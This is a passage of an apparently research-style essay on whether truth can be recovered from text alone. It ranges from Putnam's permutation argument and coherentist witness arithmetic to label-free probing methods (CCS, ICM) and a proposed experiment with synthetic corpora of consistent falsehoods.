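The invented road, with B 5 miles from A and C 1 mile beyond B, is harder to explain away, because no change of unit turns a short leg followed by a long one into a long leg followed by a short one. If the words keep their usual meanings, these documents describe a different set of distances, which could have been true but isn't.

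But even here a reader could suppose that the writers use "5" for one, "1" for two and "6" for three, so that "5 + 1 = 6" means that one and two make three. If the corpus uses those numerals elsewhere, for instance in "5 + 5 = 10", the reader has to reinterpret more symbols to keep everything true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this is always possible for someone who is allowed to reinterpret every word.

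His permutation argument works by shuffling what words refer to. Suppose Ann is a doctor and Ben isn't. Now let "Ann" refer to Ben, let "Ben" refer to Ann, and let "doctor" apply only to Ben. "Ann is a doctor" and "Ben isn't a doctor" are both still true, although all three words now refer to something else. The same works for any number of people and any vocabulary.

Putnam's own example changes what "cat" and "mat" refer to but keeps "A cat is on a mat" true in exactly the same possible worlds, so even questions about what might have happened don't expose the change. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) explains how this works. In any world where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual meanings. In all other worlds, they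 refer to things such as quarks, chosen so that the sentence is false.

Pruss (2018), in *World shuffling and quantifiers*, gives a version that shuffles whole worlds. He pairs each possible world with a partner and counts a sentence as true in a world if it was originally true in that world's partner. This preserves all the logical relations between sentences. If the actual world is its own partner, every sentence also keeps its actual truth value. Someone who knew which sentences were true and which followed from which would therefore still not know what they meant.

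Putnam aimed this argument at philosophers who hold that even an ideal theory, one that fits every observation, might be false. He thought some reinterpretation would always make such a theory true. David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that something besides our theories must restrict what words refer to. It might be the causal chain that leads from cats to people's use of "cat". Lewis preferred the idea that some groupings, such as cats, are more natural than others, such as a jumble of cherries and quarks, and so are better candidates for a word's meaning.

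Putnam argued that any such restriction, for example "words refer to whatever causes their use", is just more theory, and that its words could be reinterpreted too. Lewis objected that the restriction applies whether or not anyone states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* reports an apparent consensus on Lewis's side, though it leaves open whether newer versions of Putnam's argument escape the objection. Putnam himself eventually rejected the argument, according to the *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

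Lewis's distinction matters to a reader who has only a corpus. Adding the sentence "A mile is 5,280 feet" would not settle how long a mile is, because people with a shorter mile could write the same sentence if their foot were proportionally shorter. The reader would need an actual surveyor's tape to settle the question, since a written description of one would leave the same ambiguity.

False documents are still false. If Clara was born in 1958, an English corpus that puts her birth in 1948 is false because English speakers have settled what "1948" means. A reader who learned English only from that corpus would have no access to the practices by which they settled it.

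### Charity towards the writer

Donald Davidson had a different argument that large-scale error is impossible. In a passage quoted in *Davidson and coherence* (2012), he claims that a correct understanding of what beliefs are shows that "most of a person's beliefs must be true". On his view, someone interpreting an unknown language has to be charitable and assume that its speakers are mostly right. If the speakers call every closed shop "open" and every open shop "closed", the interpreter should conclude that they use the two words the other way round, not that they are always wrong about whether shops are open.

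A Lander University summary of Davidson's position divides charity into two principles. Under the first, the interpreter looks for logical consistency in what the speaker thinks. Under the second, she assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world that she would. An interpreter standing in front of a shop can use both principles, but a reader with only the text can use only the first, which doesn't separate two consistent accounts of a road.

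Davidson's claim is also about beliefs, and the author of a text may not believe what it says. A program that doubles every distance in a text has no beliefs about those distances, so the interpreter has no beliefs to read charitably.

### Can false mathematics be consistent?

An earlier example changed multiplication so that 7 × 5 equals 28, and then changed division to match. The resulting arithmetic is consistent only because it is true arithmetic in a different notation. Someone who reads "×" as "multiply by one less than the next number" will find no errors in it.

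Wrong answers in school mathematics generally can't be made consistent without changing what some symbol means. The usual axioms of arithmetic settle every sum and product of particular whole numbers, so a wrong result contradicts them. Clara's birthday is different, because a writer can change the date and adjust the related facts to match.

More advanced mathematics leaves some room for consistent falsehoods. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some statements neither proved nor refuted. Adding a false one as an axiom produces a consistent theory that is wrong about the whole numbers, although it still gets every particular calculation right.

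Two mathematical theories can also look like rivals when they aren't. One theory of space might start with points and define regions as sets of points. Another might start with regions and define a point by a series of regions that shrink towards it. Putnam presented these as incompatible theories that describe the world equally well. But in a reply judged convincing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barrett and Halvorson argue that they are essentially the same theory, with different notions taken as basic.

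Krestnikov's mathematical corpora don't test the indistinguishability argument, because their false rules contradict ordinary arithmetic and so leave clues that they are false. Krestnikov concludes that the training objective offers no inherent "truth compass" in these settings, which is a finding about what training does with the available clues.

### Can agreement justify a belief from nothing?

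Philosophers have debated a very similar problem for about a century. Coherentism holds that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, instead of by resting on a secure foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is only a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why a coherent set should match anything outside it. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it.

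Most coherentists respond by giving special weight to some beliefs, usually those closest to experience. Paul Thagard, for instance, gives observation reports some acceptability of their own. This amounts to adding anchors, and critics say it gives up the claim that coherence is enough.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) defended a limited role for coherence in 1946. He imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could have told many different stories, so their agreement would be very unlikely unless the story were true. But he insisted that each witness must start with at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they need none, because enough agreement between independent witnesses shows by itself that they are telling the truth.

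We can check this with a calculation. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Suppose also that every witness names the same suspect.

| Chance that each witness names the culprit | Probability of guilt after one witness | After two who agree | After five who agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
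| 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 87% |
| 30% | 30% | 62% | 99% |

C. I. Lewis was right that agreement can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If there are ten equally likely suspects and five independent witnesses, each right 20% of the time, all name the same suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 10% to 87%. But if each witness is right only 10% of the time, they are just guessing, and their agreement leaves the probability at 10%.

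Michael Huemer proved in 1997, and Erik Olsson proved more generally in 2002, that if a single report leaves the probability of guilt unchanged, and the reports are independent once the facts are fixed, then any number of matching reports also leave it unchanged. Defenders of coherentism have questioned how the proof defines its terms. On William Roche's reading, BonJour meant only that a single report leaves the story no more than 50% likely. With ten suspects, a witness whose report made one suspect's guilt 50% likely would be very informative. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

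### Scattered liars and united liars

In the proof, each witness's errors are independent of the others', but witnesses may all be honest or all be lying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all saw the crime and tell the truth, and a 90% chance that they all lie and name someone other than the culprit.

| Witnesses who name the same suspect | Liars choose names separately | Liars agree on a name beforehand |
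| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |

A single report is no evidence of guilt in either column, because an innocent suspect is as likely to be named as a guilty one. If the liars choose separately, a second matching report raises the probability of guilt to 50% and a third raises it to 90%. Agreement then creates justification that no single report provides, much as BonJour claimed. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the reports are not independent once the facts are fixed. If one witness is honest, so are the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that C. I. Lewis's weaker notion of independence allows for this, although Lewis denied that it could happen.

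If the liars agree on a name beforehand, their agreement is unsurprising and the probability stays at 10%. Similarly, a reader can't use consistency to tell a consistent false world from the true one.

### More coherent does not always mean more probable

Some philosophers hoped to show something more modest, that a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true than a less coherent one, other things being equal. They first needed a way to measure coherence. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Two statements that each have a probability of 10% and are always true together score 0.1/0.01, or 10. Unrelated statements score 1.

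In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of this general kind can do what the philosophers wanted. The example below illustrates their proof with made-up numbers. It has two sets of three statements, and three independent witnesses report the statements in each set.

| | Linked statements | Rival statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance beforehand that all three are true | 10% | 10% |
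| Chance that exactly one is false | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that exactly two are false | 0% | 90% |
| Chance that all three are false | 80% | 0% |
| Probability that all are true, after reports from poor witnesses | 40% | 31% |
| Probability that all are true, after reports from good witnesses | 95% | 98% |

Poor witnesses here are half as likely to report a statement if it is false as if it is true, and good witnesses are a twentieth as likely. The linked statements are more likely to be true than the rival statements if the witnesses are poor, but less likely if they are good. A measure of coherence depends only on the statements, so whichever set it ranks higher, the ranking will be wrong for one kind of witness.

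Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Both proofs assume that the witnesses are independent and have some credibility, which are the most favorable conditions for coherentism. The results matter less in practice, because computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that more coherent sets are usually more probable under nearly all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence also remains a good reason to suspect that something is wrong.

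### Would a false world be more complicated?

If two worlds fit the text equally well, a reader might choose the simpler one. Suppose she halves a world's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A false world that takes 10 more bits to describe than the true one then starts at odds of 1 to 1,024.

This works against a falsehood that needs excuses. Imagine that the long-road documents also contain 100 walking times that fit a 3-mile road. The writer could explain away each one with a separate excuse, such as a strong wind or a stopped watch. If every excuse takes 5 bits to specify, the false world takes 500 more bits to describe than the true one. But if the writer doubled the walking times as well, the false world would need no excuses, and a table of its distances and times would be about as long as the true table.

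Relabelling does not make the description longer either. A list of 100 yes/no facts has the same length after someone reverses every answer. A reader needs the extra instruction "reverse everything" only to derive one list from the other, whether they start from the true list or the false one.

A preference for simplicity can even favour the false version, because real families and roads are often irregular and invented ones can be made more regular. In the family described earlier, Ruth's children were born in 1955, 1958 and 1961, so a reader who prefers regular patterns would choose Clara's true birth year, 1958, over the false 1948. But if Clara had really been born in 1957, the same reader would prefer a false 1958.

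The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. For two general-purpose languages, the difference is at most about the length of a program that translates between them, so a small advantage in one language may disappear in another. Trained models may not prefer short descriptions at all. Krestnikov found no sign that adding constants to a false rule made models less likely to follow it.

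### The cost of a large lie

A person who invents a false world has to keep track of it. If a writer makes 10 connected changes and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, there is a 60% chance that all 10 are right. With 100 changes, the chance falls to 0.6%. A reader could reasonably put more trust in an account that contains more connected statements without a contradiction.

Honest writers also make mistakes, so a single contradiction proves little. The reader has to know how often honest and dishonest writers contradict themselves, and she can't learn that from two equally consistent accounts. The argument also fails for a generator, which doesn't make such mistakes.

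### Observations and other anchors

One measurement would show whether the road from A to C is 3 miles long or 6. Because each world fixes all three distances, the measurement also determines the distances nobody has checked. It doesn't determine Clara's year of birth unless something connects the two, for example if the writers who got the road right are also the ones who give 1958.

Evidence that distinguishes the true world from a consistent false one has to come from a source that whoever wrote the false world can't control. The sentence "surveyors measured the road and found it to be 3 miles long" doesn't help if the documents describing the other world contain the same sentence with "6" in place of "3". An instrument reading can distinguish the two worlds even if it arrives as text, provided the reader has good reason to think it came from the instrument.

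## What each kind of corpus does to methods that look for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs labels, which nobody can supply for a question that nobody can check, even though the model may encode the correct answer. Several groups have therefore looked for methods that work without labels. These methods assume that what the model represents as true is consistent, so that a statement and its negation never both count as true, and they search for a labelling with that property. Synthetic corpora are hard for these methods because a generator can make falsehoods as consistent as truths.

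### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It gives the model each yes/no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the added word no longer separates them. A probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. If these numbers are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

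[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after calibration, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%.

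Replacing every p with 1 − p reverses every answer. The first term becomes [(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]², which equals its original value. The second becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². This is also unchanged if the probabilities add up to 1, since 0.9 and 0.1, for example, become 0.1 and 0.9. Otherwise it can change. With 0.9 and 0.2, it falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The change reflects only a slight bias towards low numbers, which is unrelated to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues removed the bias by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so reversing the answers never changes their version of the loss.

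So CCS can at best sort statements into two groups, but it can't determine which group is true. The original paper reported the higher of the two accuracies. It also suggested that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, since "and" behaves like "or" when the labels are reversed. This test would fail on a corpus that swaps the two words, like the one about the bridge and the ferry.

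### Any consistent feature will do

The two groups can differ in something other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no feature of a question can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could track whether a question mentions an animal, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

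The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The label-free methods' accuracy at separating positive from negative reviews fell to 50%. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest difference or the two clearest clusters in the activations, sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same, some with 100% accuracy.

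The researchers then told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and added her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They may not have detected an opinion as such because, as the researchers point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

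In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer to the final question, but almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the answer she would have given, while the simpler methods mostly predicted the correct one.

Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still in the activations. The label-free methods had found something more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem, because representing what various groups believe would help a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs can be consistent.

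### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation or ICM, looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. For claims x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, the mutual predictability is

Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

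The researchers calculate each term by putting the other labelled claims in the prompt and asking the model for the missing label. Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method counts contradictions between pairs of labels, such as two different answers to one question both marked true. The score is α times the mutual predictability, minus the number of contradictions, with α usually starting at 50.

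There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the most likely label according to the model, repairs contradictions where that improves the score, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it move away from a poor labelling. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept on the first step and about a 2% chance on the thousandth.

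The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Each label supplied in the last row came from a single human annotator, so some were wrong. The CCS figures are best-case results, since they use the model's best layer and the better of the two directions.

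ICM failed when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, and its labels were no more accurate than chance, because the standard it had learned for judging poems did not include mentioning the sun.

Unlike CCS, ICM can distinguish a labelling from its reverse, because the model already associates the word "True" with some claims more than others. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims about harmlessness. It is coherent to label either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating on tests as the more harmless options, but the model assigns a higher probability to the first labelling. This also explains why the method performed fairly well when all of its starting labels were wrong.

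The advantage comes from the model's training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM as related to a more general method, which looks for the behaviour that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. This is also the behaviour the model can describe in the fewest bits. If a false account is the easiest to predict, such a method should return it. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) found that methods that use less compute achieve most of the same gains, and warns that they may fail where people hold consistent, prominent false beliefs.

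### Tests in which truth is not the most prominent feature

Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on such data in 2026. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and attributed one answer in each pair, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they added punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

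Political statements caused a different failure. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. The fix for CCS proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) made no appreciable difference in the professor test.

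Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct examples given to the methods. As they expected, CCS did worse when all the maths solutions were correct, but they were surprised that it did as well or better when all of them were wrong. In another test, the methods had to rate safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data in which at least 99% of the examples were safe. No method got more than 75% of these comparisons right except a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, which scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% with the smaller one.

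They did not run ICM itself, but used a cheaper method that had produced labels of similar accuracy elsewhere.

### Predictions for each kind of corpus

The predictions below are untested. Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs, and Ravfogel and colleagues used probes with labels.

A corpus about towns on invented roads could contain sentences such as "It is 312 miles, not 306," which supports the first answer and rejects the second. A label-free method has to choose between this sentence and "It is 306 miles, not 312." None of the text given to the model needs the word "true", which would either give the answers away or mean only "what this document claims".

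When the falsehoods are random, the generator draws a new wrong answer each time from the twenty other whole numbers within ten miles of the true distance. Even if 90% of the statements about a distance are false, each wrong answer appears in only 4.5% of them, while the true one appears in 10%. Both methods should do well. CCS should separate familiar answers from unfamiliar ones, which here means true from false, and a researcher can tell which group is true by checking the probabilities the model gives them. If the generator drew one wrong answer and repeated it, both answers would be familiar, and familiarity would no longer distinguish true from false.

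With fixed-rule falsehoods, the model learns two answers to each question. CCS compares a statement only with its opposite, so it can't use the fact that the false distances are inconsistent with one another. If each document is entirely true or entirely false, tracking which kind it is reading helps the model predict the text, and CCS may find that distinction. If documents mix true and false statements, CCS will probably find something else, such as whether the larger number comes first. That feature reverses when the numbers are swapped, so it gives the lowest possible CCS loss.

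For ICM, the layout of the corpus matters even more. In a mixed corpus, the label on one road gives no information about the next, so the model can only use frequencies. If 60% of statements are false, each false label has a probability of 0.6 and each true one 0.4, and ICM should return the false answers. A check that the legs of each road add up to the whole would hardly help at the published setting. Labelling a road's three distances to match the majority gains 50 × 3 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 61 points, while failing the check loses one point. The check would decide the result only if true and false statements were almost equally common or if it had far more weight.

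If each document is entirely true or entirely false, a long list of labels from either account makes the next label from that account almost certain. The true and false labellings then have nearly the same score, and the eight random starting labels could determine the result. Suppose the model expects one statement in ten to depart from its document's account. Five starting labels from the true account and three from the false one would then favour the true account by 81 to 1, enough to outweigh a corpus that is 90% false. At least five of the eight labels will be right in 36% of runs. When exactly four are right, the more common kind of document would decide the result, so the true account should win about 36% of the time when most documents are false and 64% when most are true. This calculation assumes an ideal predictor and ignores search errors.

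A globally consistent falsehood should give the same results as a fixed rule, except that the addition check no longer helps, because the false distances also add up.

| Falsehoods | ICM, statements mixed | ICM, whole documents true or false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | True answers, even at 90% false | True answers, even at 90% false |
| Fixed rule | The more common answers | Either account, depending mostly on the starting labels |
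| Fixed rule, with the addition check | True answers at 50% false, but the majority's answers beyond that | True answers, because the check breaks the tie |
| Globally consistent, with or without the check | The more common answers | Either account, depending mostly on the starting labels |

Wen and colleagues suspect that mutual predictability already captures complex kinds of consistency that nobody has written as rules. If so, ICM might favour the true account over a fixed rule even without the addition check. Krestnikov's smallest models showed little sign of detecting such contradictions, but larger ones might.

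More demanding consistency measures would have the same difficulty with a false world. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that a model holds on to a correct answer more firmly if it also answers related questions correctly. When other speakers contradicted one model, its accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the facts it knew most about and by 25.7 points on those it knew least about. Their measure requires the correct answers. A version without labels would have to measure agreement among the model's answers, and answers from a consistent false world agree just as well.

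### An experiment to test them

The experiment would use three sets of corpora that differ only in how the generator makes the false answers. Every corpus would contain the same roads, questions and sentence templates, with the false statements in the same places. Krestnikov's corpora did not match in this way because drawing random errors also changed which problems the generator wrote next. Krestnikov proposes choosing the problems first and drawing the errors from a separate stream of random numbers.

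The false answers could work like this:

- **Random:** each false distance is a fresh draw from within ten miles of the true one.
- **Fixed rule:** even distances are 6 miles too long and odd ones 6 miles too short. The legs then never add up to the whole, and the false answer isn't always the larger one.
- **Globally consistent:** the generator moves each town up to five miles along the road and calculates every distance from the new positions.

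In all three kinds of corpus, true and false answers should have the same number of digits, and the false answer should be larger than the true one about half the time. The positions of true answers should also be no more regular than those of false answers.

The researchers would vary the false share from 10% to 90% in ten-point steps and build each corpus in both layouts. The examples given to CCS and ICM should stay balanced throughout, as they did for Ravfogel and colleagues' probes, so that any change in the results comes from the training corpus. Training ten models for each combination would take 540 runs. Krestnikov did more than 500, including 218 on a single Apple computer, so the experiment is feasible with small models.

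Before testing CCS, experimenters should check that a model trained only on the true statements answers the questions correctly, and that a probe trained with labels can separate true from false in the mixed corpora. If either check fails, a poor result from CCS couldn't be attributed to the lack of labels.

The researchers then score each method against the generator's record. Reporting the better of two accuracies, as is usual for CCS, would hide the most important failure, because a method that marked the entire false world as true would score 100%. The researchers should report separately how well a method sorts the statements and how often it picks the true side, using a picking rule chosen in advance. Ten models are useful because a single run may be almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. If each pick were a coin toss, all ten models would pick the true side in only one of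 1,024 experiments on average.

The globally consistent corpora with equal shares can also expose flaws in the design. Either road could have been the true one, so a method that reliably picks the true side must be using some difference that the designer overlooked. A final condition could give each method one verified distance. If a method has sorted the statements correctly but not identified which group is true, that distance should raise its accuracy from about 50% on average to nearly 100%.
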